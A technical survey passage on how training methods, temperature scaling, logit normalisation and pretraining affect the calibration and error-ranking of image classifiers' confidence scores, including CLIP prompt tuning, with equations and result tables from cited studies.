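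### When a learned estimator may still be worth having

A learned estimator may help on shifted images, but the benefit varies by dataset. On tissue from a new setting, ConfidNet had the lowest AURC of all the scores that Jaeger and colleagues tested with convolutional networks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images it beat the plain softmax score but not the average over dropout passes, and on wildlife photographs from a new setting its AURC was twice that of the softmax score. A developer therefore cannot assume that a learned estimator will work well under shift, and needs labelled images from the new conditions to check. Qu and colleagues' meta-learning method might make the benefit more consistent, but they tested it under shift only for depth estimation.

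The argument is stronger when the classifier returns only a label, as a commercial system might. Neither the softmax score nor ConfidNet, which reads the classifier's internal features, can then be used. An estimator trained with the steep slope loss needs only the images and a record of which answers were right.

Luo and colleagues tested something close to this situation by training a ViT to predict the errors of a ResNet-50 that was right on 68.7% of ImageNet images. The ViT's AUROC was 74.3%, compared with 67.9% for an estimator built from the ResNet's own weights. At the fixed threshold, the ViT accepted 68% of the correct answers and rejected 68% of the errors. An AUROC of 74.3% is a real gain over having no confidence score.

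But anyone who can run a ViT as an estimator can also run it as a classifier and use the probability it gives to the ResNet's answer as the confidence score. That would require no extra training, and Luo and colleagues do not report how well it works.

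## Why better calibration can make abstention worse, 2019 to 2026

The plain softmax score performed well in the re-tests, but how well it ranks answers depends on how the classifier was trained. Label smoothing, focal loss and mixup are popular training methods that reduce overconfidence, but all three can make a classifier's confidence scores worse at separating its errors from its correct answers.

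### Three ways to discourage high scores

Ordinary training asks the network for a probability of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. Label smoothing, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes a small share $\alpha$ of that target and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. The loss for an image with true class $y$ becomes

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl[(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}\Bigr]\log p_k$$

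With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. If the network raises its probability for the true class from 0.91 to 0.999 and divides the rest evenly, its loss rises from 0.50 to 0.82, whereas the ordinary log loss would fall. Label smoothing therefore removes the incentive that Guo and colleagues blamed for overconfidence.

Focal loss keeps the labels but shrinks the loss on images that the network already handles well:

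$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 0$, focal loss is the same as log loss. With $\gamma = 2$, the loss is a hundredth of the log loss for an image whose true class has a predicted probability of 0.9, and a quarter of it at 0.5. Raising an already high score therefore reduces the loss very little. Focal loss is also biased towards low confidence. In a two-class problem where one class has a real probability of 0.9, the prediction for that class with the lowest expected focal loss is about 0.69. This bias can offset the overconfidence caused by overfitting.

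Mixup trains the network on blends of two images. It draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each pair and mixes both the pixels and the labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, so the correct score for a blended image is rarely near 1.

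Müller and colleagues reported in 2019 that label smoothing improves calibration, and other groups found the same for mixup and focal loss. These results concerned only how closely the confidence scores matched the classifiers' actual accuracy.

### Lower ECE, lower AUROC

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested the ranking directly. The team trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Calibration improved; on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss lowered it to 1.60%. The table gives the AUROC of the softmax score.

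| Images and network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 90.8% | 86.9% | 81.9% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.2% | 91.2% | 85.3% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.9% | 91.2% | 84.5% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMixer | 92.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 85.0% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 87.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
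| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.5% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ConvMixer | 86.3% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 85.9% | 85.7% | 85.1% | 84.8% |

Ordinary training had the highest AUROC in every row. Some differences, including most of those for mixup on CIFAR-100, are smaller than the variation between runs. The drop is clearest for label smoothing on CIFAR-10, which lowered AUROC by 6 to 9 points. It also more than doubled the ResNet's AURC, from 0.0099 to 0.0245.

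Mixup does better on some other measures. On CIFAR-10 it had a lower FPR-95 than ordinary training on all four networks (41.2% against 45.0% for the ResNet). It also lowered AURC on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks, mostly by making the classifier more accurate. A lower AUROC together with a lower FPR-95 suggests that the harm from mixup is among the most confident answers. Mixup may therefore do no harm when a developer withholds only a few answers, but it will probably let in more errors when the developer accepts only the most confident ones.

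*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended study by the same group, had similar results. The three methods gave lower AUROC than ordinary training in 17 of 18 comparisons across three networks and both CIFAR datasets. The exception was focal loss for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, focal loss cut the same network's ECE from 14.98% to 5.66%, but its AUROC fell slightly, from 84.9% to 84.6%.

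Their explanation splits the expected log loss into three parts in a known way. Calibration loss comes from scores that don't match the rate of correct answers. Grouping loss arises when images share a score but have different true class probabilities. The third part is uncertainty that no classifier could remove. A method that lowers all scores can reduce calibration loss but increase grouping loss, because it pushes the scores of right and wrong answers closer together. The invented classifier Flat is an extreme example of this.

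Zhu and colleagues support this account with plots of the softmax scores, in which label smoothing makes the scores of right and wrong answers overlap more. In their 2022 study, they also computed ECE on the correct answers alone and found that mixup and label smoothing made it worse. This second result is weak evidence because accuracy on correct answers is 100% by definition, so the ECE is one minus the average score, and any method that lowers those scores will raise it.

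### Training towards flat minima

During ordinary training of the ResNet on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues saw AUROC peak and then decline while accuracy was still rising. Guo and colleagues had earlier seen log loss improve and then worsen in the same way. Stopping training at the AUROC peak would have preserved the ranking of predictions by confidence but produced a less accurate classifier.

Their remedy was to steer training towards a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. They reasoned that if small changes to the weights do not turn a right answer into a wrong one, the true class must be well ahead of its rivals. They therefore guessed that flat minima would leave a wider gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. Two existing methods look for such minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) finds the nearby change $\epsilon$ to the weights $w$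 that raises the loss most, and trains the network to do well even there:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; L(w+\epsilon)$$

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights that the network had at different points in training. Zhu and colleagues combined the two.

| Images and network | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, SAM with SWA | ECE, ordinary | ECE, SAM with SWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
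| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 90.8% | 93.8% | 4.14% | 0.50% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.2% | 95.4% | 2.71% | 0.43% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 85.0% | 87.2% | 15.71% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 87.8% | 89.5% | 7.19% | 6.07% |

Both measures also improved on the other two networks, so better calibration does not have to worsen ranking. AURC fell in all eight tests. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.094 to 0.070, and its excess over the minimum possible at the network's error rate fell from 0.051 to 0.036. The network made fewer mistakes and also ranked them better, so this result avoids the problem Jaeger and colleagues raised, that a method can raise AUROC by adding easy errors.

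The gains also appeared on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, the ResNet's AUROC rose from 79.5% to 84.7%. A threshold that kept 95% of its correct answers still accepted 66% of its errors, down from 71%.

Combining SAM and SWA was not always best. SAM alone had a lower AURC for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, and SWA alone did for the ConvMixer. These experiments show that two methods designed to find flat minima improve the ranking, but either method might help for a reason other than flatness.

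### How label smoothing disturbs the ranking

In theory, label smoothing should not change how images rank by confidence. If a class has a real probability $q$ for some image, a perfectly trained network would output $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha/K$, which rises with $q$. To explain why the ranking gets worse in practice, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, look at the images that a real network fits less well.

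They first confirmed the effect on larger tasks. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel of street scenes, changing only $\alpha$ between runs. Smoothing sometimes reduced the error rate at full coverage, but as coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon did worse than ordinary ones, and more smoothing did more harm. On ImageNet, the smoothed networks had to abstain on almost every image to keep their error rate at 1%. In one street scene, an ordinary network mistook part of the pavement for road with low confidence, while a smoothed one made the same mistake with high confidence.

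The explanation comes from the gradients of the loss. Let $q_k$ be the real probability of class $k$ for an image. The gradient with respect to the logit $z_k$ is

$$p_k - q_k \;\;\text{for the log loss}, \qquad p_k - (1-\alpha)\,q_k - \frac{\alpha}{K} \;\;\text{with label smoothing}$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the effect of smoothing:

$$\alpha\Bigl(q_k - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)$$

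Training moves each logit against its gradient, so this extra term pushes the logit down. For the predicted class, $q_k$ is the chance that the answer is right, so smoothing pushes the top logit down harder when the answer is more likely to be right.

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives its top class a score of 0.8 on each of two images, but that class has a 90% chance of being right for the first image and 30% for the second. With the log loss, the gradients for the top logits are $-0.10$ and $0.50$, so training raises the first logit and lowers the second. Smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ adds 0.09 to the first gradient and 0.03 to the second, making them $-0.01$ and $0.53$. Training still separates the two images, but the difference between the gradients shrinks from 0.60 to 0.54.

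A single step has only a modest effect, and the argument concerns training, while abstention depends on new images. Xia and colleagues therefore checked the logits on images outside the training set. Among answers with the same softmax score, the smoothed ResNet-50 had higher top logits for errors than for correct answers, as their argument predicts. In the ordinary network, top logits were about equal for errors and correct answers.

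They also expected more harm on images that a network fits poorly. To test this, they added 50,889 sketches of the ImageNet classes to 40,000 ordinary photographs and had each network abstain on all but the 10% of images with the highest scores.

| Training | Sketches accepted | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1,148 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
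| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1,666 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 2,280 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 2,362 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Errors on photographs nearly tripled from the first row to the last, and errors on sketches rose almost ninefold. Smoothing had lowered the error rate over the full set of images.

Many published ImageNet classifiers use label smoothing by default because their developers tune them for accuracy. Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing was used to train many of the models that rank their answers poorly in large comparisons, including Galil and colleagues' comparison. This may partly explain why some accurate classifiers abstain badly.

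### Normalising the logits

If errors have higher top logits than correct answers with the same softmax score, a developer can use that difference without retraining. Xia and colleagues recommend logit normalisation, a correction from Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. It subtracts the mean logit $\bar z$ from every logit, divides by a measure of their overall size, and uses the largest result as the confidence score:

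$$s = \max_k \frac{z_k - \bar z}{\Bigl(\sum_{j} |z_j - \bar z|^{m}\Bigr)^{1/m}}$$

The exponent $m$ is the only number to tune, and the developer picks the value with the lowest AURC on labelled held-out images.

An image with logits of 4, 2 and 1 has a softmax score of 0.84, and so does one with logits of 6, 4 and 3. Without subtracting the mean, and with $m = 2$, their normalised scores are 0.87 and 0.77, so the image with the higher logits ranks lower. Subtracting the mean would cancel the difference between these two images. But in a network with 1,000 classes, hundreds of small logits can offset a rise in the few large ones, so the mean stays near zero and subtracting it does not remove the difference.

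In Xia and colleagues' tests, normalisation largely undid the damage from label smoothing and kept the lower error rate at full coverage. It did little for the ordinary networks, where the top logit held no extra information about errors.

By contrast, a method that normalises the logits *during* training lowered the ResNet's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 84.9% to 79.6% in the 2024 tests by Zhu and colleagues. The method was designed to detect unfamiliar objects.

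### How a temperature can reorder images

Temperature scaling also works on a finished classifier. It can change how images rank by confidence, as the earlier three-class example shows, although people often say it cannot. The order of two images at a given temperature depends on the scores of the other classes as well as the predicted one.

Write $d_j$ for the distance by which the $j$-th rival class falls short of the top logit. The softmax score at temperature $T$ is

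$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

Suppose a classifier has ten classes. On image A, one rival class has a logit 0.5 below the top one, and the other eight are too far below to matter. On image B, all nine rivals have logits 2.5 below the top one.

| Temperature | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.9996 |

The two scores are equal at a temperature of $2/\ln 9 = 0.91$. Above that temperature, B scores lower because its nine rivals together outweigh A's single, closer rival, and below it A scores lower.

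As $T$ approaches zero, the class with the second-largest logit dominates the sum, and the ranking approaches the one given by the gap between the two largest logits. At very high temperatures, all the classes below the top one count almost equally, and the ranking approaches the one given by the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Changing the temperature therefore changes how much unlikely classes affect the score.

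The usual procedure for fitting the temperature does not optimize ranking. In the 2024 tests by Zhu and colleagues, temperatures fitted on held-out images lowered AUROC on all six combinations of network and dataset, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Even when they chose the temperature on the test images, the largest gain was 0.24 points, so for those networks the softmax score at $T = 1$ was already close to the best that any temperature could achieve.

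### Repairing classifiers that rank badly

Cattelan and Silva found much larger gains by choosing the temperature that gave the lowest AURC instead of the lowest log loss. They tested this and logit normalisation on 84 already trained ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and repeated the tuning and testing on ten random splits.

To compare classifiers with different error rates, they rescale AURC. If $\mathrm{AURC}^{*}$ is the value for a perfect ranking and $r$ is the error rate, which is also the AURC of a random ranking, the normalised value is

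$$\mathrm{NAURC} = \frac{\mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}^{*}}{r - \mathrm{AURC}^{*}}$$

A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The table compares EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had the lowest AUROC in Galil and colleagues' study, with VGG-16, an older and less accurate network.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Softmax score, temperature fitted to log loss | 0.351 | 0.185 |
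| Softmax score, temperature fitted to AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Changing only the temperature removed more than half of EfficientNet's shortfall, and using the gap between its two largest logits as the confidence score worked equally well. The model's original scores must therefore have depended too heavily on unlikely classes. With normalised logits, it could answer 55% of the images at a 2% error rate, which it had not reached at any coverage with the softmax score.

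VGG-16 did not benefit, and normalisation made its confidence ranking slightly worse. Cattelan and Silva advise developers to return to the softmax score when tuning brings no clear improvement, as happened for 26 of the 84 classifiers. The other 58 improved, and normalisation needed fewer than 500 labelled images to get close to its best result. Afterwards, a classifier's accuracy almost completely determined its AURC, so the accurate models that had abstained badly were no longer outliers.

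Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to be the problem, but their results contradicted this. The classifiers that improved tended to have moderate confidence scores, while those with very high scores mostly ranked their answers well already. They suspected that label smoothing and mixup were responsible, and experiments by Xia and colleagues later supported the suspicion about label smoothing. Underconfidence also fits Galil and colleagues' observation that temperature scaling improved AUROC mainly when the fitted temperature was below 1, since a lower temperature reduces the influence of unlikely classes.

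The temperature that calibrates a classifier can differ greatly from the one that ranks its answers best. In one comparison, fitting the temperature to the log loss gave the best calibration but only small gains in NAURC. The largest gains came from scores that were no better calibrated or, like the normalised logit, are not probabilities. A developer who uses these scores has to set the abstention threshold on held-out images.

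The repairs also worked under some distribution shift without new tuning. A ResNet-50 was right on 80.8% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 58.9% of moderately corrupted ones. To reach 80.8% accuracy on the corrupted images, it had to abstain on all but 52% of them with the softmax score and all but 59% with normalised logits. On a newly collected ImageNet test set, the shares it could classify at 80.8% accuracy were 76% and 79%.

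### Where the remaining gap comes from

Even a repaired classifier performs worse than one that ranks every correct answer above every error. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) ask how much of this gap better scores could close. The analysis is also a chapter of Rabanser's thesis.

They measure the gap between the two accuracies at each coverage and trace it to noise, limited capacity, ranking, sampling, and a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift. For an image $x$, let $r(x)$ be the chance that the classifier's answer is right, and $b(x)$ the same chance for the best possible classifier. Let $A$ be the images that the real classifier accepts, and $A^{*}$ an equally large set with the highest values of $r$. A perfect ranking makes no errors until coverage exceeds the classifier's accuracy. Up to that point, the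 gap is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}_{A}[r] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{A^{*}}[1-b]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{A^{*}}[b-r]}_{\text{limited capacity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{A^{*}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{A}[r]}_{\text{ranking}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{A}$ is the average over the images in $A$. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the half of the images that it accepts. If it had accepted the best half, it would have been right on 96%, and the best possible classifier would be right on 98% of those. The gap of 10 points then consists of 2 points of noise, 2 of limited capacity and 6 of ranking.

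This equation is a corrected version of Rabanser and Papernot's, which is an upper bound with noise and capacity averaged over $A$. Their formula for capacity contains a mistake. With two classes numbered 0 and 1, it gives zero whenever the classifier answers 1, even if that answer is wrong. For example, if class 1 has a true probability of 0.3 and the classifier always answers 1, its accuracy at 20% coverage is 30%. The gap is then 70 points, but the paper's noise, capacity and ranking terms add up to only 30.

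The mistake does not affect their conclusion about calibration. A correction that preserves the order of the scores changes neither AURC nor the gap at any coverage. Histogram binning can widen the gap because it gives all images in a bin the same score, which makes the choice among them random. A method can shrink the ranking term only by changing which images the classifier accepts.

Temperature scaling can reverse the order of two images' scores, and a large change in temperature can reverse many pairs. Images A and B, for example, have equal scores at a temperature of exactly 0.91 and stay reversed at every lower temperature. Rabanser and Papernot expect reversals to matter only for a vanishingly small subset of images, since two images have equal scores only at isolated temperatures, but this overlooks how long a pair stays reversed. EfficientNet-V2-XL is a clear counterexample to their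 expectation.

Their own experimental results matched their expectation. On CIFAR-100, they trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50, with five random starts each. Temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the area of the gap nearly unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which revises the labels of uncertain images as the network learns, reduced the area slightly, and ensembles of five networks reduced it most. An ensemble can be more accurate than its members, so some of its advantage may come from the capacity term.

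Other tests varied the remaining causes. Larger networks came closer to the perfect curve on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. Accuracy at a given coverage was lower on CIFAR images whose labels people had disagreed about. The gap to the perfect curve widened as corruption became more severe, and on tissue images from a hospital that had not supplied training data. Changing the network or the images can also affect the ranking, so these tests do not measure each cause separately.

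A developer cannot compute the ranking term directly, because nobody knows $r(x)$ for a real image. Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict the classifier's errors and testing whether it does so better than the classifier's own score. If it does, the ranking has room to improve. A failure is harder to interpret, because the second model may have learned badly, as Luo and colleagues' log-loss estimator did on ImageNet.

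## Large pretrained vision models, 2021 to 2026

Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues found overconfident in 2017 were trained on 1.3 million images or fewer. Many later classifiers are trained first on a much larger general collection (pretraining) and then on images from the task itself (fine-tuning). The confidence scores of these later classifiers are often too low.

### Newer architectures

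Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 models from 16 families on 79 test sets similar in size to ImageNet. The families included Vision Transformers (ViTs), BiT (very large ResNets) and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. For each model, the team fitted a temperature on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured ECE on 40,000 others, using 100 bins with equal numbers of images.

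The ViTs, Mixers and BiTs were both accurate and well calibrated. A large ViT had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, and a smaller one had 19.4% and 1.0%. Both ECEs are below the 1.86% that the 2017 ImageNet ResNet had after temperature scaling. The later study used more bins, which usually raises ECE, so binning probably doesn't explain the improvement. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) notes that both the training methods and the meaning of "deep neural network" had changed between the two studies.

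Minderer and colleagues looked at three possible causes:

- **Size.** Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs but more accurate. At equal accuracy, ViTs were better calibrated than BiTs, and changing the size of a BiT did not close the gap.
- **Pretraining.** A small BiT had an ECE of 1.85%, 1.82% or 1.85% after temperature scaling when its pretraining set held 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. Longer pretraining lowered a larger BiT's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.
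- **Architecture.** The best calibrated families, ViT and Mixer, do not rely on convolutions, so the team suggested that architecture matters a great deal.

The evidence for architecture comes mainly from ruling out the other two explanations. Model families also differ in how their developers trained them, and the study did not use the same training recipe across architectures.

Small differences in ECE between these models are also hard to interpret. Among the BiT models, whether the more accurate ones had higher or lower ECE depended on the number of bins. Chance inflates ECE most in bins where accuracy is near 50%, so using many bins penalises the less accurate models. Galil and colleagues later found almost no correlation between accuracy and ECE across 523 models.

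Every family made more mistakes on corrupted photographs. Calibration generally got worse too, but more slowly for ViTs and Mixers. Larger models were now better calibrated as well as more accurate. The families that did best on ImageNet also did best on newly collected photographs, on drawings and sculptures of the same classes, and on photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

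### A cost comparison that leaves calibration out

Minderer and colleagues also asked whether a developer should prefer the more accurate or the better calibrated of two models. They assigned one penalty to errors and another to abstentions, and had both models abstain on the same share of images. The larger of two BiT models had an error rate 8 points lower, while the smaller had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The larger model had a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

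This comparison can't measure the value of calibration. If both models abstain equally often, they incur the same penalty for abstaining, so the model that makes fewer errors on the remaining images has the lower total penalty, whatever the penalty for each error or abstention. The number of errors depends only on the model's accuracy and how well its confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration would matter to a user who set the threshold by Chow's rule instead of fixing the share of abstentions.

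### Underconfident models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer models with three older ones on ImageNet. The newer models were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design ideas taken from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The older models were a ResNet-50, a ViT and a Swin Transformer.

The newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated, because their scores were too low. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the photographs correctly and had an ECE of 9.4%, so if it was underconfident in every bin, its average score was about 77%. The ViT classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's scores using a single number, lowered the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the ViT, so it reduced underconfidence as it had reduced overconfidence in 2017.

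The cause is still unknown. Hekler and colleagues suggest architecture, pretraining data and training methods as possible causes but did not test them separately. The amount of pretraining data alone probably does not explain the change, since the older ViT was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images. Label smoothing is a more likely contributor, because EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only strongly underconfident family in the 2021 study and also the only one trained with label smoothing.

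Under distribution shift, the older models became much more overconfident. On newly collected ImageNet photographs, their ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points, while the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points. As corruption got more severe, the newer models lost accuracy, but their ECE again fell. Some became slightly overconfident, while ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shift.

A falling ECE is weak evidence of robustness in this case. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers the scores, so a model that starts out underconfident becomes well calibrated before it becomes overconfident as the shift grows. Minderer and colleagues described this effect in 2021. After they fitted a temperature on clean photographs, the ECE of EfficientNet-NoisyStudent rose with corruption, as it did for every other family.

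The same effect explains how temperature scaling can do harm. Suppose a two-class network outputs logits of 1.2 and 0 on clean images, which gives a confidence of 77%, and is right on 86% of them. On blurred images, the larger logit falls to 1, which gives a confidence of 73%, and accuracy falls to 74%. A temperature of 0.66 raises confidence on the clean images to 86%, matching accuracy, but it also raises confidence on the blurred images to 82%, which is 8 points too high.

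| Images | Accuracy | Score before scaling | Score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Blurred | 74% | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The scaling removes a 9-point error on clean images but increases the error on blurred images from 1 point to 8.

This happened with EVA, where temperature scaling raised ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two highest levels of corruption. Scaling also worsened EVA's calibration on the newly collected photographs. For ConvNeXt, it helped on those photographs but not on the ones selected to fool a ResNet-50. It helped the older ResNet and ViT on both sets, because a temperature above 1 reduces overconfidence even if it doesn't remove it. The newer models still seem to have some advantage, since they had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift, even after rescaling.

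That advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on medical images. On corrupted photographs of skin lesions, ECE rose along with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues infer that the models' earlier robustness came from pretraining on large amounts of similar data rather than from their design. On four medical datasets, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers, the opposite of what the 2021 study would suggest.

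### Calibration when the images really change

Most of these tests used artificially damaged images or new versions of ImageNet. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the images changed for practical reasons, such as a different mammography scanner or tissue stain, or wildlife cameras in new places. Some models started from random weights and others from pretrained ones, including CLIP and DINOv2.

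The models that started from pretrained weights were substantially better calibrated, and a further test indicated that their larger size was not the reason. Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none, often on specialised tasks. The BiT experiment compared different amounts of pretraining data, so its finding that more data left calibration unchanged is compatible with this result.

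A developer can make temperature scaling more robust by adding unrelated pictures to the held-out images. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary images. With pretrained models, this gave the best calibration, averaged over ordinary and shifted images, on six of the eight tasks. It worked even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. However, it often raised ECE on ordinary images.

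For averages of three models, using the textures often made the results worse. An ordinary temperature worked better, fitted to each model before averaging if the images were likely to change, and to the average if they weren't.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that, without later rescaling, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation, which rewards a network for spreading its probability over several classes, gave the best-calibrated scores under shift. They measured ECE and the Brier score, so they would not have noticed the damage to ranking that Xia and colleagues found with label smoothing.

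Satellite images are a harder case. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), temperatures fitted on clear images hardly changed calibration on cloudy ones. Under moderately heavy cloud, one pretrained model had an ECE of 40.0% before temperature scaling and 40.3% after.

Hekler and colleagues also measured calibration but not ranking, so it is unclear whether their underconfident models would abstain well. They may not, because the classifiers whose rankings Cattelan and Silva repaired also tended to have moderate scores. Rescaling ConvNeXt might therefore improve its ranking, but this would need to be tested.

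### How CLIP gets a probability from a list of labels

An ordinary classifier has a fixed set of outputs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can sort images into any classes that a user names. It learned from images paired with text, and it has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. The user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class. CLIP computes the similarity $s_k$ between the image and each phrase, multiplies it by a constant, usually 100, and applies the softmax:

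$$p_k = \frac{e^{100\,s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{100\,s_j}}$$

Multiplying by 100 is the same as dividing by a temperature of 0.01. If an image has similarities of 0.27 to "cat", 0.25 to "dog" and 0.22 to "fox", CLIP gives "cat" a score of 0.88. Without the multiplication, the score would be 0.34, barely above the one third that each label would get if all three were scored equally. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem in pretrained models generally, and notes that a temperature chosen on labelled images from one source often fails on another.

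The score also depends on which other labels the user supplies. Here is the same image with three lists, where "lynx" has a similarity of 0.26:

| Labels supplied | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|
| cat, fox | 0.99 |
| cat, dog, fox | 0.88 |
| cat, dog, fox, lynx | 0.66 |

Only the list of labels has changed. If the picture does show a lynx, the first list leads to a wrong answer with a score of 0.99, because the softmax divides all the probability among the labels it has. An extra label either lowers the top score or becomes the new answer. The effect varies between images, and adding "lynx" would hardly change the score of a photograph of a lorry. A new list can therefore change how images rank by score as well as the calibration, and a threshold set with one list may not suit another.

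CLIP is fairly well calibrated without fine-tuning if it is given a sensible list of candidate classes. Minderer and colleagues found that it was fairly well calibrated on ImageNet for its level of accuracy. In *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) split the classes in each of 11 datasets into two groups and measured an average expected calibration error of 3.6% for one group and 4.4% for the other.

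### Tuning on some classes and testing on others

Developers often adapt CLIP by prompt tuning. CoOp, a common version, replaces the words "a photo of a" with numbers and adjusts them to classify a few labelled images correctly, while both of CLIP's networks stay fixed. The tuned model can still take new class names, because the learned numbers go in front of them.

Wang and colleagues tuned CLIP with seven methods, using 16 images per class from one group of classes, and tested it on both groups. They also fitted a temperature on held-out images of the tuned classes and applied it to the new classes. The table gives the average ECE over the 11 datasets.

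| Method | Tuned classes | New classes | New classes, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 3.58% | 4.43% | 5.20% |
| CoOp | 2.95% | 13.84% | 12.95% |
| CoCoOp | 3.71% | 6.29% | 9.18% |
| MaPLe | 2.76% | 5.77% | 6.68% |
| ProDA | 5.11% | 4.27% | 7.70% |
| KgCoOp | 5.83% | 4.36% | 8.49% |
| ProGrad | 5.76% | 4.22% | 10.25% |
| PromptSRC | 3.76% | 3.84% | 6.77% |

CoOp tripled ECE on the new classes. The effect varied widely. ECE was 28.4% on aircraft types and 26.9% on textures, but only 1.8% on pet breeds, where it was lower than untuned CLIP's.

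Wang and colleagues conclude that tuned models tend to be underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. Their averages only partly support the conclusion about new classes, because four of the seven methods had a slightly lower ECE there than untuned CLIP. Three of those four, KgCoOp, ProGrad and PromptSRC, use the original CLIP as a guide during tuning. This keeps calibration reasonable on new classes, but KgCoOp and ProGrad were among the worst calibrated on the classes used for tuning.

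Temperature scaling made calibration on the new classes worse for every method except CoOp. If a model is underconfident on the tuned classes, the fitted temperature raises its confidence on all classes, including new ones where it was already high enough. No single temperature suits both groups. Fitting the temperature on the new classes instead reduced CoOp's ECE there to 7.56% but raised it on the tuned classes from 2.95% to 13.05%.

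Their own remedy gives each new class its own correction, based only on the class names. They found that confidence was too high for classes whose text representations lay far from those of the tuned classes. For each new class $c$, they measure the average distance to the five nearest tuned classes, $d_c$ in the original CLIP and $d'_c$ in the tuned one. If the model predicts class $c$, they multiply all the logits for that image by

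$$\gamma_c = e^{\,d_c - d'_c}$$

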